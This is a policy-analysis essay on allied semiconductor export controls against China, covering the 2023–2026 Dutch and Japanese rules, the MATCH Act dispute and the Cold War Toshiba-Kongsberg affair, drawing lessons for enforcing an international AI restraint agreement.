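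The three governments could hardly have used the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral agreement on controlling exports with military uses, because its members change its control list only by consensus and Russia is a member. Coordinating among themselves meant that no other country could veto the controls.

Japan published draft rules on 31 March 2023 and took comments for a month. The trade ministry issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation of the official texts. The rules require an export licence for 23 types of equipment. The International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) lists eleven for depositing films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one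 each for heat treatment and inspection.

The Dutch government told parliament of its planned export controls on 8 March 2023. It published the rule on 30 June, and the rule took effect on 1 September, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The rule applies to ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. The government issued it under an article of the European Union's export regulation that lets a single member control additional goods for reasons of public security, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *New Dutch export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. The Dutch therefore did not need other members to agree.

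Even then, ASML believed that its existing licences let it keep delivering until the end of 2023. The Dutch government partly revoked one of these licences shortly before it expired. The Dutch controls did not affect most Chinese buyers until 1 January 2024, nearly 15 months after the American rules.

Meanwhile the American government had gone further, publishing rules on 17 October 2023 that required an American licence for two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, if the buyer was one of a limited number of advanced Chinese factories. ASML therefore needed American permission to ship these Dutch machines from the Netherlands. On 7 September 2024 a wider Dutch rule brought both models under Dutch licensing. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) said that, under the American regulations, the company would now apply to the Dutch government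 instead. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) said that officials would judge each application separately and that the rule was not an export ban.

The last step in this series came on 2 December 2024, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued two new foreign direct product rules. Such rules apply American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The United States had applied them to advanced chips since 2022, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended them to chip equipment. One new rule covers certain advanced machines bound for China, whoever the buyer is. The other covers a wider range of equipment for particular companies on the Entity List, the bureau's list of foreign organisations it considers a threat to American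 interests.

A machine can fall under these rules because it contains a chip from a factory that has American tools. Since nearly every chip factory has some, the bureau told exporters to treat any chip in a machine as a warning sign that the rule on listed companies might apply. A Japanese company might therefore need an American licence to ship an advanced etching machine to China from a factory in Malaysia, but it would not need one to ship the same machine from Japan, because the bureau exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

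Other countries could obtain an exemption from the rule on advanced machines by adopting equivalent controls, which meant putting the equipment on their own control lists and applying the same policy to licence applications. The 33 countries did not have to meet these conditions because the bureau exempted them by name.

### What China bought before the rules took effect

China used the time to buy equipment. Its share of ASML's sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 percent in the second and 46 percent, or €2.44 billion, in the third, according to TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023). From January to July, Chinese imports of Dutch lithography machines rose 64.8 percent from the previous year to $2.58 billion. This was already more than ASML had expected to sell to China in all of 2023, according to Shen's *Chinese imports of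 ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* (2023).

China's purchases of other equipment grew as well. In June and July 2023, around the time Japan's rules took effect, China imported $5 billion worth of chip equipment, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools* (2023). In the third quarter, most of which fell after Japan's rules took effect, imports from Japan were still about 40 percent higher than a year earlier. China's total imports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 rose 46 percent to $27.4 billion, according to Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*.

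The value of Chinese equipment imports from the Netherlands rose tenfold in November 2023, two months after the Dutch rule took effect, but not all of this increase was a rush to beat the rules. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, of a Berlin think tank, pointed out in TechNode's *China's chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023) that ASML needed about 18 months to fill an order. For machines to arrive in late 2023, Chinese companies would have had to order them in the spring or summer of 2022, before the American rules existed. The Dutch government had approved most of the November shipments by early 2023. It could have stopped many of them by acting sooner, but its delay didn't create the demand.

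The congressional committee obtained ASML's unit sales for the company's financial years 2022 to 2024. The table shows how much of the world total went to China.

| Type of ASML machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV (without the water layer) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The share kept rising in 2024, when the Dutch rule was fully in force, because Chinese companies switched to an older model. Their orders for the advanced NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the older 1980i nearly tripled. The 1980i can also make 7-nanometre chips, but less efficiently. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China bought about 90 of the 129 immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2024. The institute describes a two-year window for stockpiling. That is about right for the older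 models, which the Dutch did not control until September 2024, but the window for the newest DUV machines was closer to 15 months.

ASML's revenue followed the same trend, though less sharply, because China buys cheaper machines. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) puts China's share of revenue at 29 percent in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024. In 2025 China accounted for 33 percent of machine sales, excluding servicing, although ASML had predicted about 25 percent as late as July. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* confirms that its DUV business in China was stronger than expected. According to TrendForce, the company predicted that China's share would fall to about 20 percent of total sales in 2026. The Dutch takeover of licensing for the 1970i and 1980i evidently did not cause a sharp drop in sales.

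CSIS thinks Chinese companies bought equipment earlier than they otherwise would have. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to absorb what they had. The American government had also said it would update its controls every year, which gave buyers a reason to stock up before each update.

The extra machines' effect on China's AI industry is harder to estimate. The American government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies would produce over 14 million. Other analysts expected Huawei's total to reach 800,000, but mostly with parts that TSMC had made before the controls stopped it. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's capacity at 1 to 2 percent of the American-led industry's. It also expects China's stock of DUV machines to be able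 to print the 1.6 million processor parts that Huawei wanted for 2026. The stockpile may therefore matter more in later years than it did at first.

The Dutch needed almost 11 months from the first American rules to put their own into force, and another four until the old licences ran out. A restraint agreement would leave less time, since the response window in Gan's example starts at 12 months and then shrinks. But most of the Dutch delay came from negotiating and writing new law. Once a licensing law existed, the government was able to withdraw a licence before it expired. A restraint agreement could save time by requiring every ally to pass the necessary law before joining.

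### Finding the gaps

The United States could easily see that its allies' companies were still selling to China. ASML publishes China's share of its sales every quarter, China publishes customs figures, and journalists reported the 2023 surge as it happened. By December 2024 the American bureau had concluded that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign equipment that depended on American technology. It based the new rules partly on supply chain data on the widespread use of American tools in chip factories.

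The congressional committee obtained more detailed information by asking the five large toolmakers for customer data, which it collected over 11 months. ASML and Tokyo Electron cooperated although they are foreign companies. The committee found that the same five Chinese chipmakers, all on American restriction lists, were among each toolmaker's 30 largest Chinese customers. An adversary could hardly have obtained these figures from the companies, which gives some support to the idea that a leader has better access to its allies than a rival does.

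It was much harder to establish what buyers did with the machines. A Chinese factory could legally buy a 1980i to make older chips and then use it for 7-nanometre chips. Companies could also buy for one another. Three of the five shared customers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, did not appear on an American list until December 2024, although suspicions about their links to Huawei were already public. The United States had the same difficulty with its own companies. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that the United States restricted only later rose by about $2 billion. The committee does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

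These controls are a weak test of monitoring under noise. Immersion machines cost tens of millions of dollars each, and ASML ships little more than a hundred a year, so they are far easier to count than training runs in data centres. China, the rival, was also the customer, so it knew what it was buying from the Netherlands without American officials telling it. But under a restraint agreement, China would be the party in doubt about what happened inside allied countries.

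### Inducements and threats

The American government made it easier for the allies to agree by making its own companies give up sales first, keeping the talks secret as the allies wished, and letting them write rules in their own legal terms. In December 2022 it also put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the leading Chinese lithography company, on the Entity List, which made it harder for the company to buy foreign parts. CSIS thinks this probably helped persuade the Dutch and Japanese, because it held back a potential competitor of ASML and Nikon.

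The Japanese and Dutch rules followed an American request, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2023). At the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked ASML's licence to export machines that cost €80 million to €90 million each. It did so under American pressure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024).

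The US rule of October 2023 put some Dutch exports under American control. The Dutch could end this by licensing the machines themselves, which they did 11 months later. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, gave national security as the reason. Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls* interprets the decision as an attempt to regain control over Dutch trade. Both motives are plausible. A bloc leader might well copy the method, because a rule that lapses when the ally adopts its own gives the ally a reason to act without punishing it outright. But the leader also gives up some control. Dutch officials now decide which factories may buy the 1970i and 1980i machines, and they may be more lenient than American officials.

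The exemptions of December 2024 used this incentive less consistently. A country outside the group of 33 could earn an exemption by matching American policy, but Japan and the Netherlands already had theirs. The bureau justified the exemption from the rule on listed companies partly on the grounds that the 33 governments had the authority to control the equipment, though this did not mean they would use it. The United States could still remove a country from the list of exempt countries if it was dissatisfied, but that threat put little pressure on an ally that did not believe the United States would carry it out.

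Japan and the Netherlands had adopted countrywide controls similar to the American ones on the most advanced equipment, but they had not matched American restrictions on sales of other equipment to particular Chinese companies. According to the committee's figures, the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million worth of equipment in 2024 to companies that were on an American restriction list at the time of sale. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion worth to such companies, and ASML sold $2.98 billion. The American toolmakers' sales to these customers had fallen by 56 percent since 2022, while the share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined worldwide revenue that came from them had more than tripled.

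These sales do not prove that either ally broke a promise. The lists are American, and Dutch and Japanese companies could usually sell to listed companies legally. The January 2023 understanding is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered these customers. The committee recommended that the Secretary of State assess how far the two allies were complying with existing arrangements. It also wanted the United States to apply foreign direct product rules if the allies would not match American controls, an idea that members of Congress took up in a 2026 bill, the MATCH Act.

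The United States did not enforce its controls strictly at home either. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker asked for 196 licences to sell to SMIC or its affiliates. The American government approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved sales very likely did not include the most advanced equipment. American toolmakers had also moved production for China abroad, partly to avoid controls that applied only to shipments from American soil. According to CSIS, their sales to China were 1.6 times American exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up business that American companies were finding ways to keep.

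### Who answered to China

The United States did not take responsibility toward China for its allies' actions, and would not even confirm publicly that they had agreed to anything. CSIS attributes the secrecy to fear of retaliation, since China had often used trade restrictions to punish other governments. *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), from the Polish research institute OSW, notes that the Japanese and Dutch rules do not name China. Formally, they also apply to exports to other countries. The Japanese and Dutch governments each presented their rules as a decision about their own security.

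In public, at least, China held the Dutch and Japanese governments responsible for their own rules and complained to them directly. In January 2023, before the Washington talks, the foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin urged "the relevant countries" to uphold the multilateral trade system. A year later, after the Dutch government partially revoked ASML's licence, he called on the Netherlands to be impartial and to protect the two countries' common interests, according to The Standard's *Dutch ax set to plague Chinese chipmakers*. DIGITIMES Asia reported that Beijing also reacted strongly to Japan's list.

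China also took material measures in these years, some aimed at the United States alone. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In July 2023 it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would need a licence whatever their destination. On 3 December 2024, a day after the new American rules, it banned exports of both metals to the United States. China may have singled out the United States because it blamed the bloc leader most, or because the United States had itself adopted the strictest controls, so these measures do not show whom China blamed for the Dutch and Japanese controls.

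Secrecy helped the United States recruit its allies, but it would be a serious problem in a restraint agreement, where the rival has to see that the leader has disciplined an ally. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch might never publish some changes, such as a decision to refuse most applications to export a certain machine. An observer would then have to infer the policy from sales figures months later. Under a restraint agreement, the ally would have to be willing to let the leader report on its conduct to the government whose retaliation it fears.

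### Quiet coordination or reluctant compliance

CSIS called the January 2023 understanding a major diplomatic achievement, and there is a good case for this view. Less than four months after the American rules, the Netherlands and Japan, the two allies whose companies could most easily have undermined them, had agreed to help. Both had binding rules within a year, although ASML and about ten Japanese suppliers stood to lose business. China still has no EUV machines, and its orders for ASML's most advanced DUV models stopped. The secret talks and separate national laws also avoided the vetoes of a larger group and spared both governments a public choice between Washington and Beijing.

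The congressional committee's figures support a less flattering account, in which the allies did little more than they had to do to avoid American rules on their own exports. China spent $38 billion on the five toolmakers' products and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The allies acted late, left older machines on sale for another year and kept supplying companies that the United States considered dangerous. In late 2024 CSIS warned that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and comparatively few of the benefits, because they still encourage China to build its own equipment.

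The order of events suggests that each account is right about a different period. The allies agreed to the first round of controls nine months before the United States claimed authority over the 1970i and 1980i, so the claim cannot explain their decision, but they knew that Washington had already used such rules on foreign-made chips. Pressure explains more of the second round, in which the Dutch took over controls that the United States had imposed first. By 2025 the allies still had not matched American restrictions on particular customers, despite persuasion and the threat of further American claims of authority.

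The allies accepted a list of machines more readily than American judgements about which Chinese companies were dangerous. Each government could see exactly what it was giving up, and customs officers could apply the list by checking model numbers. Restrictions on customers required the allies to trust American intelligence about a company's hidden owners or plans, and to keep changing their policy as new companies appeared. An AI restraint agreement would involve both kinds of decision. A bloc leader could probably persuade its allies to register every large cluster of AI chips, but would find it harder to make them shut one down just because the leader's analysts believed the company using it was training a forbidden model.

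## The 2026 dispute over forcing allies to match American controls

American companies are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced chip factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies are. Lithography machines need spare parts, calibration and software updates, so this gap matters more as China's stock of machines grows. A ban on sales doesn't affect the immersion machines that Chinese companies stockpiled in 2023 and 2024, but without the manufacturer's engineers, those machines would probably print fewer good chips as they aged.

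In April 2026 several members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It would set a deadline for allies to match American controls on sales and servicing, and apply American law to the companies of allies that missed it. The Dutch government has spent much of the year trying to stop the bill, with growing support from the rest of Europe.

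### Which machines and which factories

In April, Michael Baumgartner, a congressman from Washington State, offered a detailed version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It covers "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and parts that no "country of concern" makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the State Department could add others. Allies would have to require a licence to sell this equipment anywhere in those countries, and officials would normally refuse one.

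The definition covers a category of DUV lithography machines and drops one of the technical limits in the existing American rules, so more models qualify. The bill would restrict the sale and servicing of ASML's immersion machines in particular, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

For certain factories, the controls would go further and cover almost any goods that American export law can reach. Baumgartner's version mostly describes these factories instead of naming their owners. It covers any factory in a country of concern that makes advanced chips. It also covers the factories of SMIC and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, which an earlier defence law names, if American rules already restricted them at the start of 2026. Factories that foreign companies already own in China are exempt. Chinese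 makers of chip equipment are covered too, which would make it harder for China to build its own chipmaking machines with foreign parts.

The bill therefore asks for the restrictions on particular customers that the allies had not matched by 2025.

### What happens when an ally misses the deadline

Under the April version, American agencies would open talks with the allies as soon as the bill became law and would have 90 days to list the equipment and the factories. By day 240, they would have to tell Congress which allied supplier countries, if any, had not adopted matching controls. The Commerce Department would then have to apply American controls to equipment from those countries.

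The department could withdraw the exemptions of December 2024. It could also restrict what foreign companies do with American parts, such as the light sources in DUV machines. If that was not enough, it could claim authority over nearly any foreign machine, since the machine would need to contain only one chip made with American tools. The department would write to the heads of the foreign companies, without going through their governments, and warn them of the penalties.

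An ally that matched the controls would keep its own licensing system, and its officials could still approve a sale in exceptional cases. If an ally did not match them, American rules would prohibit its companies' sales to the listed factories outright.

The Secretary of Commerce could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. The secretary would first have to certify that the allies concerned were taking verifiable steps towards matching controls, and that the delay served American security despite the risk of further stockpiling. An ally could therefore take up to 300 days, only slightly less than the 11 months the Dutch needed after October 2022.

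Under the bill, the department could lift its controls once an ally had matched them. If it later found that the ally had weakened its rules or become lenient in granting licences, it would have to restore the American controls within 60 days. The leader of a bloc in a restraint agreement would want a similar power, because an ally can pass a strict law and then enforce it loosely.

### Opposition in The Hague and Brussels

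By late June, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice in a short time to discuss the bill. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, seemed mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

In November the Dutch government objected more publicly. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

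On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He said the US bill's restrictions went much too far and could stop ASML from doing any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Sjoerdsma was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it and consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report that Ma cites.

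EU trade ministers met on 30 November and raised their objections with the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, by video. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls were effective and had no leaks, and he offered closer coordination on an equal footing. The EU shares the American security aim but objects to pursuing it through coercion, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that the Commission was nonetheless considering retaliation.

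Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). The Dutch parliament also wrote to American lawmakers, warning them that they could undermine the technological lead they wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

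The organised opposition is European, but Japan has a similar stake because the bill would also restrict Tokyo Electron's sales and servicing in China. Japan is not in the EU, so it could not call on the EU's trade powers if it chose to resist.

### What ASML expects to happen

Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, since IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill threatens up to $9 billion of its sales. But ASML can bear the loss better than it could two years ago, because it now depends less on China and demand for AI chips brought record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion.

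Dassen's argument is still plausible. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to use a worse Chinese machine. If it cannot buy from ASML, Chinese toolmakers gain a guaranteed customer and a factory in which to improve their product. But China has had a strong reason to build its own machines since at least 2022, so the bill would add to an existing effort. The bill's restrictions on parts would also slow that effort. It is uncertain whether the extra demand for Chinese machines would outweigh the loss of foreign parts, and the answer probably differs by type of machine.

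### From a separate bill to the defence bill

Supporters of the MATCH Act have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Baumgartner offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). By mid-July there was a move to include it along with two other export-control measures aimed at China. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

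On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to the plan, so his was the last approval it needed, Faisal reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The MATCH Act was therefore close to passing, but Congress had not yet released the final defence package.

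Faisal reports that the version lawmakers negotiated would give allies 150 days to match American controls, compared with 240 in both of Baumgartner's texts. In 2023 the Dutch took nearly six months just to put their first controls into force after announcing them. If American agencies still had 90 days to draw up their lists, allies would have only 60 days after seeing them. Such a short deadline would make American controls more likely to take effect even against an ally that was trying to comply.

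Under the other term, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, instead of facing a complete ban. This may be a smaller concession than it appears, because the April version also called for licences and required agencies to certify that officials would normally refuse them.

### Would a deadline solve the allies' problem?

Supporters of the bill argue that no ally will leave the Chinese market first, because each government fears that its companies would lose customers while competitors elsewhere kept selling. A common deadline would remove this fear. The bill's stated aims include a level playing field, and American toolmakers have reason to want one, since they lost sales to restricted Chinese customers while ASML and Tokyo Electron gained them.

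The argument is strongest for companies that compete directly, since the Japanese and American governments can each reasonably worry about losing sales to the other's toolmakers. It is weaker for ASML, which dominates lithography. ASML could lose some immersion sales to Nikon if only the Dutch left the Chinese market, but the competitors that worry Dassen are Chinese, and they would benefit even if every ally left at the same time.

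The Dutch reaction is some evidence against the supporters' diagnosis. If the Dutch wanted to leave the market and feared only that others would stay, they should welcome a law that made everyone leave together. They have lobbied against that law for months, which suggests that they would prefer to keep selling whatever Japan does. Alternatively, they may accept the goal but reject the method. A date negotiated by the allies would solve the coordination problem just as well, and the understanding of January 2023 came close to that.

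The supporters' best reply is that negotiation has had enough time to align the controls and hasn't done so. Nearly four years after that understanding, Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to service machines that American companies are barred from servicing.

Critics of the bill say that coercion makes allies less willing to cooperate, and that alignment depends on their willingness. The record is mixed. The Dutch kept cooperating after the American claim of authority in October 2023, and later adopted the control themselves. In June 2026, the Netherlands joined an American chip pact while it was fighting the bill. But the 2023 claim covered two older models and a limited number of factories. The MATCH Act threatens most of ASML's business in China, and this time the Dutch have turned to the EU. The effect on allies' willingness won't be known until the United States next asks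 for something it cannot compel.

The bill also gives allies grounds to suspect a commercial motive. It forbids the Commerce Secretary from using the waiver in ways that harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. That may be fair to companies that have already given up sales, but it means the United States would set rules for allied companies while protecting their American competitors. Allies would have the same suspicion under an AI restraint agreement if American officials ordered a European company to stop a training run while American companies still had the most capable models.

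### What discipline costs the leader

In Fearon and Laitin's model, group members punish a neighbour without harming themselves. The MATCH Act is already causing trouble for the United States, though it has not yet changed any Dutch rules. The US trade representative has had to defend the bill to European ministers, the president will hear about it at a summit, and American exporters may face European countermeasures. A bloc leader would face similar trouble every time it disciplined an important ally, which would happen often under an agreement with frequent false alarms. The trouble would be smaller if allies had agreed to the penalties in advance, because the leader would then be enforcing their own promise.

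The model also assumes that other members will help punish the culprit, or at least not take its side. In this dispute, other members sided with the ally under pressure, as European governments did in 1982 when Washington tried to stop their companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Germany has its own interest, because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. Measures against one ally's company easily hurt companies in several others. Large AI data centres have similar ties, with owners, suppliers and customers in different countries.

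A coalition of allies could help a bloc. If the EU agreed to a set of AI limits, the United States would have one partner to persuade instead of perhaps 27, and the EU could help enforce the limits on its own members. But the United States would then be negotiating with a group large enough to refuse, and could no longer promise China that its allies would comply.

China has encouraged the split. Global Times and People's Daily Online present the bill as an attack on the sovereignty of America's allies, which suits Beijing while the allies' controls are aimed at China. Under a restraint agreement, China's interest would partly reverse, because it would want Washington to be able to make the Netherlands comply. Every public quarrel between the two governments would give China a reason to doubt that Washington could do so.

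### Defiance, delay or permission

If the MATCH Act became law and ASML engineers were still repairing machines at an SMIC factory a year later, an outside observer could not tell why. The Dutch government might have refused to change its rules, or promised to change them and fallen behind. Dutch officials might also have licensed the work, or American officials might have decided not to enforce the law, as the Dutch have said they would ask them to.

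Baumgartner's June text would let agencies report to Congress in confidence that all allies had complied or that the deadline had moved, and congressional committees would have to keep those reports secret. If day 240 passed without new American rules, an outsider could not tell whether every ally had met the deadline or some had received more time. The secrecy provision does not mention the list of allies that have failed to comply, but that list would also go to Congress and might not be made public.

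A restraint agreement would give China a right to know whether American allies were complying, which it does not have for the way they apply their export controls. China might want to retaliate if an American ally kept a data centre running past its closing date in defiance of the agreement, but wait if the closure was only delayed. If the United States had given the ally permission, the United States would itself be in breach. China would have to establish the reason within the response window, so the agreement would need to require each bloc leader to tell the other about every extension it granted, including the reason and end date.

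## Western export controls in the Cold War and the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

The United States spent most of the Cold War persuading its allies not to sell advanced technology to a rival. It did this mainly through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which opened in Paris in January 1950 and closed in March 1994. CoCom eventually had seventeen members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO.

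Two disputes in the 1980s show how much Washington could learn about its allies' companies and how far it could control them. In the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Both governments moved to tighten their laws after the sale became public. In 1982, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline but gave up within five months.

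### An embargo without a treaty

The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that CoCom's founders had ever put their understanding in writing. Members kept three shared lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses. They changed the lists only by unanimous agreement, and their decisions were not legally binding. They kept the proceedings secret because publicity might have forced some governments to withdraw.

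A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse. In 1977 members made 1,087 requests. The committee rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. The United States also made 419 of the requests itself, partly because its companies led the world in computers. American officials often missed the 18-day deadline for answering other members' requests, and some foreign businessmen suspected them of delaying competitors on purpose.

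Each government policed its own companies. CoCom had a staff of about a dozen and no power to punish anyone (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). A government could also leave a sale unreported. In 1976 an American company wanted to sell metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, and the US government supported the request because a French company had already sold similar ones. But France had never asked CoCom for permission and would not admit to the sale, so CoCom turned the American company down.

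In the early years, Washington could use aid to put pressure on its allies. In 1949 it gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to cut off aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to communist states, but it never did so. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American officials sometimes agreed to an exception so that they would not have to punish the ally that wanted the sale. The effect was similar to shielding, since the ally made the sale and kept its aid, but the officials were not hiding a violation. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the threat was weaker.

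### Nine axes declared as two

Around the end of 1979, a Soviet trade organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, to find a supplier of large milling machines, which cut metal into shape. Wicken (1988) reconstructs the resulting deals in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, agreed to supply four machines for $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. The Soviet buyers insisted that the computers controlling the machines come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker. Kongsberg's computer division, which was losing money and at risk of closure, signed a contract worth about $2 million in April 1981.

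Whether the sale was legal depended on the number of axes, the directions in which a machine can move or turn. Moving along many axes at once lets a machine cut complicated curves. CoCom's rules allowed controllers for two axes, and a government could license three, but the Soviet order was for nine. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis version. Toshiba Machine gave Japan's trade ministry the name of a simpler machine and said the equipment would help improve an electric power utility in Leningrad, but the machines went to the city's Baltic shipyard in 1983 and early 1984. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists a second Toshiba Machine sale in 1983, of four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, which the company described as drilling machines.

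Nobody in either government compared the machines with the forms, because customs officers in both countries lacked the means to inspect such goods and checked the paperwork instead. Wrubel reports that Norway had six officials overseeing export licences in 1987, while the American licensing office had 488. Norwegian officials probably also trusted Kongsberg because the state owned it. In 1977 the company had given the ministry a list that described its new controller as outside the embargo. Some later applications referred to this list without saying how many axes the controller could handle.

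The companies made little effort to hide anything else. They shipped the machines directly instead of through a third country. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to inspect them, and Japanese and Norwegian staff travelled to Leningrad to install them. Western intelligence services apparently noticed none of this until 1985.

### An insider's letter

Kumagai, Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, helped to arrange the sale and later exposed it. After Wako Koeki dismissed him, he allegedly threatened to talk unless Toshiba paid him. He received nothing, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials later said they had worked out the sale from a series of clues, one of which, according to King's College London, was quieter Soviet submarines. Both accounts may be true, but in either case the machines were running before Washington knew about them. Kumagai wrote four years and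 eight months after Kongsberg signed its contract, a delay several times longer than the response window in Gan's example.

The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair is poor evidence that a leader sees its allies better than a rival does. The United States had troops in Japan and shared intelligence with Norway, and the US Navy had a missile contract with Kongsberg. None of these ties revealed what the two companies were writing on their export forms. The Soviet Union knew far more, but only because it was the customer, as China later was for chip equipment. The leader in a restraint agreement could easily be in Washington's position, relying on allied governments that have themselves been deceived.

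The US government also lacked a clear view of its own companies. After customs officers began a campaign against illegal technology exports in 1981, they found 2,851 illegal shipments worth $177 million in little more than two years.

Kumagai's letter did not lead to quick action. CoCom informed Japan, but the Japanese response did not satisfy the Americans. A year later, two senior Pentagon officials took the details to Tokyo. Even then, Japan opened a full investigation only after the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, contacted his Japanese counterpart. Norway heard about the case in late January 1987. Its trade ministry checked Kongsberg's applications and found no violation, but this check would probably have missed one if the applications were false.

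The Norwegians had some reason to be sceptical. American officials had accused Norwegian companies before, and the accusations had not held up on closer examination. The defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, compared them to crying wolf. False alarms can therefore be a problem within a bloc, because allies that have investigated several will be slower to act on the next warning, even if it is true.

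It did not help that the Pentagon's representative told the other CoCom members about the matter without first informing the rest of the American delegation. The Pentagon's export-control office was fighting a move in Congress to loosen American controls, and Wicken thinks it publicised the affair to strengthen its case. The accusation was true, but an ally could reasonably question the Pentagon's motives for publicising it.

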